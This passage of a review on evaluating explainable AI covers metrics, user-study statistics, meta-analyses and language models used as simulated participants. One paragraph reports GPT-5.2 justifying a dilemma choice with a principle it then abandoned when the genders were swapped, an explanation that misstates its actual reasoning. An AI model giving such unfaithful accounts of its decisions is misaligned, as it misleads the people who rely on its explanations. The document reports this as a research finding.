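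Liedeker and colleagues infer that people preferred smaller changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive explanations for obesity levels. This inference requires higher numbers to mean better ratings, but participants used 1 for "definitely yes" and 4 for "definitely no", and the researchers don't mention reversing the scale before the analysis. If they did not reverse it, people preferred the opposite in both cases. Either way, how the metrics related to ratings differed by dataset, so none of them could replace ratings in every case.

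Combining metrics did not help much. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with several kinds of statistical model, and most predicted new ratings worse than guessing the average. In their detailed example, which predicted satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the best combination used three metrics and reached an R² of 0.33. That figure is probably too high, because it is the best of 127 attempts on 25 counterfactuals.

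The study could reliably detect only large correlations, of about 0.50 or more, within each dataset. Liedeker and colleagues argue that this is enough, because a metric would need a strong correlation with people's ratings to be a useful substitute for them. That is reasonable if the aim is to replace ratings, but a metric with a correlation of 0.3 could still help researchers discard the worst explanations.

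The ratings also varied little, which tends to lower correlations. One method generated all the counterfactuals, and their average overall ratings had a standard deviation of just 0.22 on a scale from 1 to 4. A wider range of explanations, including some very bad ones, might have produced higher correlations.

More importantly, these ratings record people's opinions, not their performance. In Baer and colleagues' study, 59% of people shown fully correct explanations agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40% of those shown explanations that were 70% correct, although accuracy in that group was close to guessing. Ratings correlated with accuracy only when explanations were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43). A metric that fails to predict ratings might therefore still predict what people can do.

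### Poor substitutes or a minimum standard

Researchers can interpret this evidence in two ways. Metrics may be poor substitutes for results from people, because scores are weak predictors of whether an explanation will help. Or metrics may be useful as a minimum standard, because explanations with low scores are likely to mislead people. The two interpretations differ on what a low score means, but under both, a high score does not guarantee that an explanation will help.

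Comparisons of explanation methods suggest that automated metrics are poor substitutes for testing with people. None of the metrics tested predicted human performance well, and the most useful method differed between tasks. But the study of dog and everyday photographs used metrics that measured plausibility rather than correctness, and the studies that tested correctness metrics compared only three to six methods.

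They also had too few participants to detect modest effects. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, people's accuracy fell by about half a percentage point for each point of correctness lost between 100% and 70%. If real methods behaved the same way, a 5-point difference in correctness between two methods would change people's accuracy by only about 2.4 points. Detecting that difference reliably would take more than 1,000 people per method, but Colin and colleagues had about 30 per method in each task.

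Two findings suggest that a good correctness metric could serve as a minimum standard, screening out explanations of little use. Baer and colleagues showed that a large loss of correctness harms people's predictions, and Selbæk and Hammer showed that some metrics almost always rate a badly damaged explanation below the original. But these findings come from different data and different kinds of damage, and none of these studies tested both together.

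There is less evidence that bad explanations are worse than none. Colin and colleagues conclude that they are because their placebo scored 0.95 and 0.94 on two tasks, but it scored 1.02 on the third, and they report no significant difference between the placebo and no explanation. Irrelevant explanations didn't clearly increase the fraud analysts' losses either. In the study of everyday photographs, a heatmap that ignored the classifier did about as well as GradCAM. A minimum level of correctness may matter more when people depend on the explanation, as they did with the random curves, than when they can judge the picture for themselves.

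Using a metric as a minimum standard has somewhat better support, provided that the metric measures correctness and the score is very low. There is almost no support for choosing between two reasonably good methods because one scores slightly higher.

### An experiment to separate the two readings

A larger version of Baer and colleagues' experiment could show which of these readings is right for one task. They propose testing more levels of correctness between 70% and 100%. The experiment would also need a group without heatmaps and a group with random ones. An easier task, on which people without heatmaps score perhaps 65%, would make it possible to see whether bad explanations lower scores.

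The researchers would also need to replace the simulated AI with a real trained model so they could compute deletion, infidelity and other metrics for every heatmap. They would first have to confirm that the model relied on the peak or valley. They could give half of the participants smooth heatmaps and the other half grainy ones to measure how much appearance matters when correctness stays the same.

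If people's accuracy varies as much as it did in the original study, detecting a 5-point difference between two groups would take about 250 people in each. Six levels of correctness and the two control groups would therefore need 2,000 people. At the £3 Baer and colleagues paid each participant, this would cost £6,000, or £12,000 with full-sized groups for both styles of heatmap.

If metrics set a minimum standard, people who see low-scoring heatmaps should be less accurate than people who see none, and above some score, further improvements should have little effect on accuracy. If metrics are poor substitutes, scores should not predict people's accuracy even at the low end, although accuracy might still depend on the true overlap. If accuracy rose steadily up to the highest scores, that would contradict both readings and support using the metric to rank methods for this task.

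## Are results from human studies comparable?

A metric may fail to predict human results partly because those results often conflict with one another. In the 97 papers that Rong and colleagues surveyed, explanations had mixed effects on trust, usability and people's demonstrated understanding of the model. About half of the studies that measured trust did not find a positive effect. Results were more consistent for self-reported understanding, which generally improved when people saw explanations but is weaker evidence than demonstrated understanding.

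Defenders of automated metrics take such conflicts as a sign that nobody can compare methods across user studies. Sokol and Vogt, who consider user studies invaluable, accept much of this criticism in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* They write that researchers adopted user studies quickly and without clear guidelines, and tend either to reuse "(questionable)" protocols from earlier papers or to invent new ones. Pičulin and colleagues found similar problems in the 607 papers they reviewed, where most of the studies lacked baselines and placebos, were not reproducible, and did not discuss their limitations.

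In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) tried to combine experiments on whether explanations help people classify things correctly. The search found 235 papers that tested a relevant kind of explanation on people and measured their performance, but only 27 (11%) were similar and complete enough to combine.

| Reason for leaving a paper out | Papers |
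|---|---|
| No control group | 82 |
| Unsuitable design, such as the same people working under several conditions | 47 |
| No objective score of right and wrong decisions | 37 |
| No explanation available during the task | 19 |
| Participants predicted the model's output instead of deciding for themselves | 15 |
| No standard deviation, even after a request to the authors | 8 |

Many of these papers may be sound. A forward simulation study answers a different question, and a study that compares two explanation methods directly can rank them without a control group. But readers can't combine their results with those of other studies.

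### Why similar studies give different results

Results from human studies can be hard to compare, partly because the studies use different tasks. Some use a proxy task that stands in for the real one, such as predicting an AI's answer instead of making a decision with its help. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca et al., 2020) reports experiments in which people judged the fat content of food from pictures. Results from the prediction task did not show which explanations would help people decide, and ratings of trust and preference did not predict how accurate their decisions would be. If one paper reports simulation gain (how much explanations improve people's predictions of the AI's answers) and another reports decision accuracy, the method with the larger number may be the less useful one.

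Participants also differ. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined results from 420 papers about people working with generative AI and found that crowdworkers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants did. The two groups were in separate experiments, so different tasks may explain the gap. Still, if one team tests its method on crowdworkers and another tests a rival method on doctors, readers can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from the methods.

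How an explanation is presented can matter as much as what it contains. Sokol and Vogt cite evidence that drawings of decision trees mislead people into thinking the top feature is the most important. The same tree written as a list of rules might not cause this mistake, so two studies that present the same tree differently could reach opposite conclusions.

The accuracy of the model may have the largest effect on results. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) compared people who decided alone, with an AI's prediction, or with a prediction and an explanation. The predictions tended to make people more accurate, but the study found no conclusive evidence that adding explanations helped further. The strongest predictor of people's accuracy was the AI's accuracy.

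Differences in AI accuracy can distort comparisons between studies. Suppose people follow an AI's advice 80% of the time, whether or not it is right, and their own answers in the remaining cases are right 60% of the time. With an AI that is 90% accurate, they will be right in 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 84% of cases. With one that is 75% accurate, they will be right in 72%. If one study tested method A with the first AI and another tested method B with the second, A would seem 12 percentage points better even if neither method's explanations had any effect.

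Differences in task, model and type of participant affect comparisons between studies. A single experiment that randomly assigns people to methods uses the same task, model and type of participant for every method, so such differences can't favour one method over another. Incomparability is therefore a much bigger problem when collecting scores from separate papers than when testing two methods side by side. Automated metric scores from separate papers have the same problem, but rerunning a metric with matching settings is much easier than repeating an experiment with people.

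### What a placebo controls for

The choice of control group can change a study's result. In a 1978 psychology experiment, people at a photocopier were more willing to let someone with a small job go first if that person gave a reason, even an empty one such as needing to make copies. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that AI explanations can work in the same way, and that almost any explanation will raise satisfaction compared with none, unless it is obviously false. If so, nearly every method will look good when the control group gets no explanation.

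Suppose people rate their satisfaction at 4.0 out of 7 with no explanation, 5.0 with a placebo and 5.2 with a real explanation. A laboratory that compares the real explanation with no explanation will report a gain of 1.2 points, and one that compares it with the placebo will report a gain of 0.2. Both figures are correct, but only the second measures the value of the information in the explanation.

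*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* proposes replacing the group without explanations with a placebo group. For measures of performance, it is better to have both, because a placebo can distract or mislead people, which makes a real explanation look more helpful by comparison. In Colin and colleagues' task with huskies and wolves, GradCAM scored 1.34 and the placebo 0.95 relative to no explanation, so GradCAM's score relative to the placebo was 1.34 / 0.95 = 1.41. The difference between 1.34 and 1.41 is small, but a placebo that greatly reduced performance could make a useless method look good.

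Placebos also differ between studies. Colin and colleagues used a heatmap that did not depend on the classifier, while the fraud analysts saw random or irrelevant features and apparently noticed the difference from real explanations. Two studies that both report a gain over a placebo may therefore have measured it against different baselines.

### How many people a comparison needs

Small samples can make studies conflict even when their designs are identical. Take two explanation methods with which people correctly predict a model's output 72% and 66% of the time, and suppose that individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

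n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × s² / d²,

where s is the standard deviation and d is the difference between the methods. The value of z₁ depends on how strict the test is, and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the usual 5% level. The value of z₂ depends on how often the experiment should detect a real difference of this size. For 80% of the time, known as 80% power, it is 0.84. This gives

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15² / 0.06² ≈ 99 people per group.

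Ranking five methods requires more people because it involves ten pairwise tests, each of which could give a false positive. To account for this, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so each test must be significant at the 0.5% level. This raises z₁ to 2.81.

| Comparison | Level for each test | People per group | People in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair of methods | 5% | 99 | 198 |
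| All ten pairs among five methods | 0.5% | 167 | 835 |

With only 50 people per group, an experiment would detect the 6-point difference about half of the time. If two laboratories ran this experiment, there would be about a 50% chance that only one would report a significant difference. Readers might attribute the disagreement to the participants or the interface when it was due to chance. This could explain some of the mixed results in Rong and colleagues' survey.

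Small experiments also overestimate the differences they detect. With 50 people per group, a difference has to reach about 5.9 points to be significant. If the true difference were 3 points, any significant result in the right direction would be at least about twice that size.

The number of people needed depends heavily on the standard deviation of the scores. In Baer and colleagues' group with fully correct explanations, it was 23.7 points. At that level, comparing two methods would require about 245 people per group, instead of the 99 needed at 15 points. Asking each person more questions can reduce the standard deviation, because part of the variation comes from luck on individual questions. If a 20-question test has a standard deviation of 15 points, an 80-question test would lower it to about 12, and 64 people per group would be enough, provided the longer test did not tire participants.

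Recruiting this many lay participants is affordable. At the rate Kim and colleagues paid, the experiment with 835 people would cost about $1,200. Most expert studies cannot get this many participants.

### What pooling the studies shows

A meta-analysis combines many small studies into one estimate. Because the studies use different tasks, researchers first put the results on a common scale. One such scale, Hedges' g, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. In the example above, g is about 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.4.

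They then check whether the results differ by more than chance would produce:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q.

Here k is the number of results, and Q is the sum of their squared distances from the average, with more precise results weighted more heavily. If the results differed only by chance, Q would be about k − 1 and I² would be close to zero. Haag compared explained AI advice with unexplained advice in 68 pairs of groups and found a Q of 133.48, so I² = (133.48 − 67) / 133.48 = 50%. This means that about half of the variation between the results was not due to chance.

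*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) had earlier pooled nine papers on the same question. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies of trust. Vaccaro and colleagues published two meta-analyses of AI assistance in general, in 2024 and October 2026. AI agents update the newer one by searching for papers and extracting their results.

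| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Effect and 95% interval | I² | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | Explained advice and advice alone | g = 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 57% | Explanations |
| Haag, 2026 | Explained advice and advice alone | g = 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 50% | Explanations |
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | Explained advice and no AI | g = 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 85% | Advice and explanations together |
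| Haag, 2026 | Explained advice and no AI | g = 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 86% | Advice and explanations together |
| Atf and Lewis, 2025 | Explainability and trust | Correlation of 0.196 (0.174 to 0.218) | 78% | Trust, not performance |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Person with AI and person alone | g = 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | Not given here | AI help in general |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | Person with AI and person alone | g = 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) | 93% | AI help in general |
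| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | Person with AI and the better of the two alone | g = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) | 94% | AI help in general |

Only the first two rows isolate the effect of explanations on decisions, and both averages are very small. With a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, Haag's average of 0.09 would be a gain of about 1.4 points. A single experiment would need over 1,900 people per group to detect that gain reliably, but Haag's comparisons averaged about 113 people each. Studies of this size should be expected to conflict.

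The results in the table also depend heavily on the control group. In Haag, the benefit of explained advice is much larger when the comparison is with unaided people (0.52) than with people who had the advice alone (0.09), which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the AI's predictions.

The average is a poor guide to what an explanation will do in a new setting. Schemmer and colleagues estimate that true effects elsewhere could range from −0.59 to 0.74. At the same standard deviation, that is anything from a loss of about 9 percentage points to a gain of 11. In their sample, one study of diabetes decisions found clear gains, and the study by Alufaisan and colleagues found clear losses. The two meta-analyses share some data, so their similar averages do not independently confirm each other.

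Haag's analysis partly supports user studies. When he removed the five most unusual results, I² fell from 50% to 15% and the average barely changed, so most of the remaining studies were compatible with one another. But removing unusual results always makes the rest agree better, and he had already excluded almost nine tenths of the relevant papers to make the studies comparable.

The estimated effect also depended on the quality of the studies. Haag rated each study's risk of bias from features such as unclear random assignment and the exclusion of participants after the experiment had begun. Explanations had an average effect of 0.05 in low-risk studies, which is not significantly different from zero, and 0.28 in high-risk ones. Only four of the 33 studies were high-risk, but without them the overall effect falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, so the evidence that explanations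 help on average depends on those four.

Pooling results across studies has not shown which kind of explanation works best. The average effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and the differences could easily be due to chance. The interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so they might be considerably worse than feature attributions or somewhat better. The averages also come from different experiments with different tasks, so they are a poor basis for a ranking.

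The trust result is harder to interpret. A correlation of 0.196 means explainability accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. Atf and Lewis call the correlation moderate in some places and weak in others, and also give it as 0.194 with a different interval. They say they excluded qualitative studies without the necessary statistics, but they describe 30 of their 90 studies as measuring trust with qualitative methods such as interviews. Even a reliable correlation would not show that explanations are useful. In one study they describe, explanations raised trust in a model's predictions more for false claims about COVID-19 than for true ones.

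Vaccaro and colleagues' newer analysis found that AI improved people's performance more in experiments where it gave an explanation. This is weak evidence for explanation methods, because those experiments may have differed from the others in many other ways, and the authors present the finding as exploratory. The analysis also included only generative AI, not simple predictive models or shallow classifiers, so it doesn't cover much of the work on heatmaps and SHAP charts. The negative result in the last row is about whether people and AI should work together at all, so it isn't evidence that explanations do harm.

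### What better studies could fix

Supporters of user studies can reply that most of these problems have known remedies. Psychology faced similar problems when a large project replicated only 36% of the papers it tested. Collins writes in *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* that preregistration and open data have since become common in psychology. In a preregistered study, researchers state their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to try several analyses and report only the one that worked. Preregistration would address some of the bias that Haag found, but it wouldn't make results from two different tasks comparable.

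Results from human studies would be easier to compare if researchers shared their data. Haag excluded eight papers because their authors did not reply to a request for a standard deviation, which anyone could have calculated if the participants' answers had been published. Those answers might also have let Haag include some of the 37 papers that lacked a suitable score. If researchers also published their interfaces and pictures, a second laboratory could test a new method under the same conditions as the first.

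Common tasks would make human studies easier to compare, because every study would use the same model, inputs and display. HIVE already offers a framework of this kind for images, but its two tasks ranked the methods differently. Several shared tasks would therefore be safer than one, though researchers might still design methods that do well only on those tasks.

Results from medical trials can be comparable even though patients vary greatly. Researchers can compare two drugs that were never tested against each other if separate trials tested each one against a placebo. The same calculation works for explanations. If method A beats a placebo by 12 points in one experiment and method B beats the same placebo by 6 points in another, the estimated difference between A and B is 6 points.

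This indirect comparison needs more participants than a direct one because it combines the uncertainty of both experiments. A direct test of A against B needed 198 people for 80% power. The indirect comparison needs 198 in each of four groups, or 792 in total, and it also assumes that the two experiments had similar tasks and participants. Testing the methods side by side is therefore better whenever possible.

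Medical researchers move from small trials to larger ones as a treatment proves promising. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) recommends the same for explanations, but points out that publishing in computer science discourages this. A large study of existing methods contains no new method, so it is hard to publish, especially if the methods fail. Preregistration and shared software would not change this unless conferences also accepted such papers.

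The comparison with medicine is limited because a pill contains the same chemical in every trial, while a SHAP chart depends on the model it explains and on how someone chose to draw it. Sokol and Vogt therefore propose testing the parts separately. Researchers would mainly use metrics to test the algorithm that produces an explanation, and experiments with people to test how to present it. Each tested part could then go into a library for others to reuse.

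Sokol and Vogt suggest that counterfactual methods need no further tests on people, only checks of their output, because earlier research has thoroughly tested this kind of explanation with humans. This would save many experiments, but they may overestimate how much is settled. Haag's average of −0.02 for counterfactuals is no evidence that they improve decisions, and in Liedeker and colleagues' study, the features associated with good ratings differed between datasets. Parts that work well separately may also fail in combination, so the finished explanation would still need testing on the people who will use it.

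## Can language models replace human participants?

Ranking five explanation methods reliably can take more than 800 participants, so some researchers use LLM simulators instead. An LLM simulator is a large language model that does a human participant's task in forward simulation, which is to predict another model's outputs. Researchers use simulators mainly for scale. Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 answers from people, while Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected about 800,000 predictions from five language models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Unlike a deletion score, simulation results are meant to measure whether a reader can use the explanation. But LLM simulators can replace a user study only if language models benefit from the same explanations as people.

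In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), Chen and colleagues proposed SimEvals, an earlier method that used a simpler stand-in for participants. Researchers train an algorithm on the information a participant would see, including the explanation, and test it on the questions a participant would answer. Chen and colleagues compared the algorithm with people on three tasks. For forward simulation they used Hase and Bansal's published results, and for each of the other two tasks they recruited 80 people, 20 per explanation setting.

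The comparison was meant to show that the algorithm does relatively well with explanations that help people and relatively badly with those that don't. With 20 people per group and individual scores that vary by 15 percentage points, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more. The comparison can therefore show whether the algorithm picks out a very good explanation, but not whether it ranks similar ones correctly. An algorithm trained on many examples may also use patterns that no person would notice.

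### How an LLM simulator produces a score

A language model needs no such training, because researchers can put everything in a prompt. *ConSim* (2025), by Antonin Poché and colleagues, uses the following procedure for text classifiers:

1. The researcher describes the task and the possible classes. For example, the task may be to identify people's professions from short biographies.
2. The simulator receives 20 texts with the classifier's predictions, along with explanations.
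3. The simulator predicts the classifier's output for 20 new texts, without explanations.
4. The score is the share of predictions that match the classifier. The researcher repeats the test with the explanations removed from the prompt, and the difference between the two scores is the gain.

The classifier is right on half of the 40 texts and wrong on the other half, a safeguard that Hase and Bansal also used.

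*ConSim* tested concept-based explanation methods, which break down the classifier's internal activity into concepts and describe each one, for example by listing the words that activate it most. Sparse autoencoders and two older techniques, non-negative matrix factorisation and independent component analysis, did best. Principal component analysis and singular value decomposition (SVD) did worse than giving no explanation.

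In September 2026, Poché and a largely new team published a replication, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They used different classifiers, a different simulator and 50 random selections of texts instead of 5. The ranking was broadly the same, with sparse autoencoders first and SVD near the bottom. This suggests the ranking is fairly reliable, but the replication had no human participants, so it could not show whether the ranking would hold for people.

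### Solving the task instead of simulating the classifier

The replication also found that simulators could do well without any explanation. On several datasets they scored above 0.7 when the prompt contained only the task description and the class names, with no examples of the classifier's predictions. Because the classifier is wrong on half of the test texts,

score = ½ × (agreement where the classifier is right) + ½ × (agreement where it is wrong).

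| Simulator's behaviour | Agreement where the classifier is right | Agreement where it is wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the true answer | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Makes some of the classifier's mistakes | 100% | 40% | 0.70 |
| Also makes some mistakes of its own | 90% | 50% | 0.70 |

A simulator that solved the task perfectly would score only 0.50. To reach 0.70, a simulator must make at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, although the prompt contained no information about them. This is probably because the same texts mislead both models. If a surgeon's biography mentions only patients and a clinic, for example, both may answer "physician". A score of 0.72 with an explanation could therefore look like a success even if almost all of it comes from the simulator's own attempt at the task.

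The evidence is more direct for IMDB film reviews. Given only the task description, all four simulators gave the true label more than 90% of the time. They matched the classifier only about half the time, as one would expect from simulators that ignore its behavior.

Adding explanations changed the scores very little. With three of the simulators, concept-based explanations generally raised scores by one to three percentage points. Feature attributions clearly raised scores with only one simulator, and free-text explanations did not clearly raise them with any. With the fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, every type of explanation lowered the average score.

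Very different explanations could produce the same score. One classifier had to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. A sparse autoencoder associated dentists with "D.D.S." and "teeth", while SVD listed words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against the dentist class. Both methods scored 0.712 on average.

The small gains could mean that the explanations contain little information that the simulator lacks, or that the simulator does not use helpful information because it can answer without it. The experiments cannot show which is true. Instructing a simulator to imitate the classifier even where it would answer differently generally lowered the simulator's scores. Explanations helped most when the classes were hard to distinguish, such as anger and annoyance. The simulators were fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and did no step-by-step reasoning, so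 stronger ones might make better use of explanations.

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, found a similar problem with tabular data. They tested systems in which a language model explains a classifier in ordinary language. A language model then uses the explanation to predict whether an edit to the input will raise or lower the classifier's output. Guessing would score 0.50. On familiar datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, the highest score was 0.74, achieved by a language model that had no explanation tools and relied on general knowledge.

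The researchers then retrained each classifier without its most important feature, which made general knowledge a worse guide. The score fell to 0.60 or 0.68 (the paper gives both figures), while a system that checked its claims by querying the classifier stayed at about 0.70. The difference was much larger in a computer game whose AI players the researchers had trained to pursue particular goals, such as collecting diamonds. The language model without tools scored 0.14, and the system that checked its claims scored 0.46. Relying on general knowledge therefore seems to work less well on unfamiliar tasks, although this study had no human participants either.

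### Hiding the names of the classes

*ConSim* tried to block the shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1", so the simulator has to work out what each label means from the examples and explanations. But an explanation can simply reveal the label's meaning. To demonstrate this, the replication tested explanations that consist only of the class name, such as "surgeon" for "Class 0". These reveal what the label stands for but contain no information about how the classifier chose it.

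This explanation beat every method tested when the names were hidden, scoring 2.2 percentage points higher than sparse autoencoders and 13.8 points higher than no explanation. It made almost no difference when the names were visible.

This result also casts doubt on the ranking that the replication recovered. The ranking combines tests where the class names were visible with tests where they were hidden, and the methods differed mostly when the names were hidden. Words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth" identify the dentist class almost as clearly as its name does, so part of the lead of sparse autoencoders may come from revealing the labels. They also ranked first when the names were visible, but only by 1.3 to 1.8 points.

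Removing class names from the explanations would not solve the problem, because synonyms have the same effect. The replication recommends using the bare class name as a control. If a method doesn't score higher than this control, its score may come entirely from revealing the labels.

### Language models' explanations of their own answers

A language model can also explain its own answers, and a simulator can test whether these explanations help predict the model's later answers. Mayne and colleagues asked 18 models questions based on seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five language models, four of them among the 18, then saw each answer with and without the model's explanation. They predicted what that model would say about a case that differed in at most two features.

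Their score, normalised simulatability gain, is the same measure as the share of possible improvement in the earlier user-study example. For Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 70.4% to 81.2%. That is 10.8 of a possible 29.6 percentage points, a normalised gain of 36.5%, the highest in the study. The lowest of the 18 averages was 11.0%, for the smallest Qwen model.

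These averages include some negative results. The Moral Machines dataset contains questions about whom a vehicle should hit when it cannot avoid everyone. On this dataset, the gains were negative for all the Gemma 3 models and the two smallest Qwen models. The gain for Gemma 3 12B was −30.4%, so explanations increased the predictors' errors by almost a third.

GPT-5.2 gave a misleading explanation in one dilemma, where going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, but anyone who had believed the explanation would have predicted that it would go straight again.

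Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family (for example, Claude instead of Gemini) that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the replacement explanations still produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of it did not depend on such knowledge. This may be because the models decide in similar ways, or because almost any sensible explanation helps the predictors.

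Some evidence supports the second possibility. When the first model's answer stayed the same, the predictors wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without explanations, but in only 12% to 20% with them. Part of the gain therefore comes from correcting a bias in the predictors. If people do not share this bias, explanations may help them less.

The gain also depends on which language model makes the predictions. Calculated from the reported accuracies, the normalised gain was about 23% to 24% for the two most accurate predictors and 33% to 36% for the other three. The five predictors ranked the 18 models similarly, with a Kendall's W (a measure of agreement from 0 to 1) of 0.75. The study did not compare the predictors with people.

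### People and language models on the same questions

Hong and Roth (2026) compared human participants with language models in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*. They recruited 28 student volunteers and used two language models as judges, GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4.1. Both the volunteers and the judges saw a yes-or-no question with a model's answer and predicted that model's answer to a follow-up question, first without the model's explanation and then with it. The volunteers saw explanations only from GPT-4, while the judges also saw explanations from two other models.

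People's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% with explanations. GPT-3.5 gained an average of about 30 percentage points and GPT-4.1 about 15, so a researcher who relied on these models as judges would have greatly overestimated the benefit to people. Even the 2-point gain could be due to chance, or to practice, since participants had already seen the questions once.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. People had to guess, but the judges could decline to answer, and declining counted as a mistake. The table shows GPT-3.5's results for one type of follow-up question, with GPT-4's step-by-step explanations.

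| | Without explanations | With explanations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 44.2% | 77.2% | +33.0 points |
| Correct, among those answered | 80.8% | 85.4% | +4.6 points |
| Correct, among all questions | 35.8% | 65.9% | +30.1 points |

Most of the gain came from answering more questions. If GPT-3.5 had guessed on the questions it left unanswered and been right half the time, its accuracy would have risen from 63.7% to 77.3%, a gain of about 14 points instead of 30. Similarly, people's confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5 while their accuracy barely changed.

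Hong and Roth also checked how often the judges and people made the same prediction. They report agreement of 60.1% without explanations and 59.1% with them, which are the averages for GPT-3.5 according to their detailed results. For GPT-4.1, the stronger judge, average agreement was only about 57% with or without explanations. If people and judges each said "yes" half of the time, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and 60% agreement would give a Cohen's kappa of only 0.2.

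Agreement also varied greatly with the type of question. When the follow-up added background facts, GPT-3.5 agreed with people 82% of the time after seeing explanations. When the follow-up changed an assumption, for instance by asking about Mount Fuji if the sea were 4,000 metres higher, they agreed only 30% of the time. Explanations helped people most on questions with added facts (6 points), but the same model's explanations helped GPT-4.1 least on those questions (1 to 2 points). The human figure is based on only about 100 predictions, so a larger study may not find the same contrast.

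These results don't show how well stronger simulators would match people, because both judges are old models. But GPT-4.1 agreed with people slightly less often than GPT-3.5 did, so a more capable model is not necessarily a better substitute.

### Descriptions of a model's internal features

Researchers also use language models to test descriptions of a network's parts. A sparse autoencoder may find thousands of features inside a network, too many for people to check each description. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated such checks for single neurons. One language model reads texts that activate a neuron and describes what they have in common. A simulator then uses the description to predict how strongly each word in a text will activate the neuron. The description's score depends on how well these predictions match the real activations, measured for example by their correlation.

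Suppose a description reads "words about dentistry" and the test sentence is "The dentist cleaned her teeth yesterday".

| | The | dentist | cleaned | her | teeth | yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.95, so the description would score very well. But the result depends on which texts the researcher chooses. If the feature also responds to law degrees, a test using only texts about dentists would not reveal it.

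This test has an advantage over simulating a classifier, because the simulator cannot do well just by working out the true label of a text. The score still measures only what a language model can do with the description. To compare the score with human judgement, researchers could give people the same descriptions and texts, ask them to mark the words that should activate the feature, and check whether the same descriptions score highest.

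The *ConSim* replication compared two ways of describing internal concepts by measuring how well the simulator predicted the classifier with each. In five of six types of prompt, lists of the words that most activate a concept did better than descriptions written by a language model. People might still find a short phrase easier to use than a list such as "Hematology/Oncology, hospital/clinic, Hematology, patient-centered, preventative". A researcher who used only the simulator to choose between the formats could therefore pick the wrong one for human readers.

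### What would justify using a simulator instead of people

To be a useful replacement for people, a simulator must produce the same ranking of explanation methods as they do, on tasks that were not used to design it. Its accuracy does not have to match theirs. If every explanation helps the simulator twice as much as it helps people, the methods will still be in the right order. Testing on other tasks matters because researchers can adjust the prompt, the simulator and the number of examples until the results match one user study, but that match may not carry over to the next task.

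A good test of a language model as a simulated participant would use some tasks to develop the simulator and keep the rest for a final comparison. People and the simulator would do each of the remaining tasks with the same explanation methods and with no explanation, and researchers would compare the human and simulated rankings of the methods. They should also split the human participants randomly into two halves and check how well the halves' rankings agree, because a simulator can't be expected to match a human ranking that is mostly noise.

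Ranking five methods on ten tasks would cost about $12,000, based on the earlier estimate of about $1,200 per task. This is affordable for a test that could replace many later studies. But the result would apply only to similar explanations, tasks and people. A simulator that matches lay people on film reviews may not match radiologists. Researchers would also need to repeat the test whenever they replaced the underlying language model, since one of the four simulators in the replication did worse with explanations, while the others generally did better with concept-based ones.

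Agreement between language models and people would also mean little if the task were flawed. When class names are hidden, both could use an explanation that reveals them, and both would rank it highly. Simulators can already help find such flaws before a user study begins. If a simulator scores 0.7 without any explanation, or does best when the explanation is only the class name, the researcher should change the task before paying participants.

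## Can one standard serve every use of explanations?

A hospital choosing heatmaps for its radiologists and an auditor checking whether a lender's model relies on race may both ask which explanation method is best. Some researchers believe a shared list of properties and tests would make methods comparable for everyone. Others argue nobody can rank methods until they know what the explanation is for.

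### Two shared lists

Nauta and colleagues combined the qualities that earlier writers wanted from explanations into twelve, which they call the Co-12 properties.

| Group | Property | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | The explanation is true of the model |
| | Completeness | It covers all of the model's behaviour |
| | Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations |
| | Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations |
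| | Contrastivity | It shows why the model gave this output and not another |
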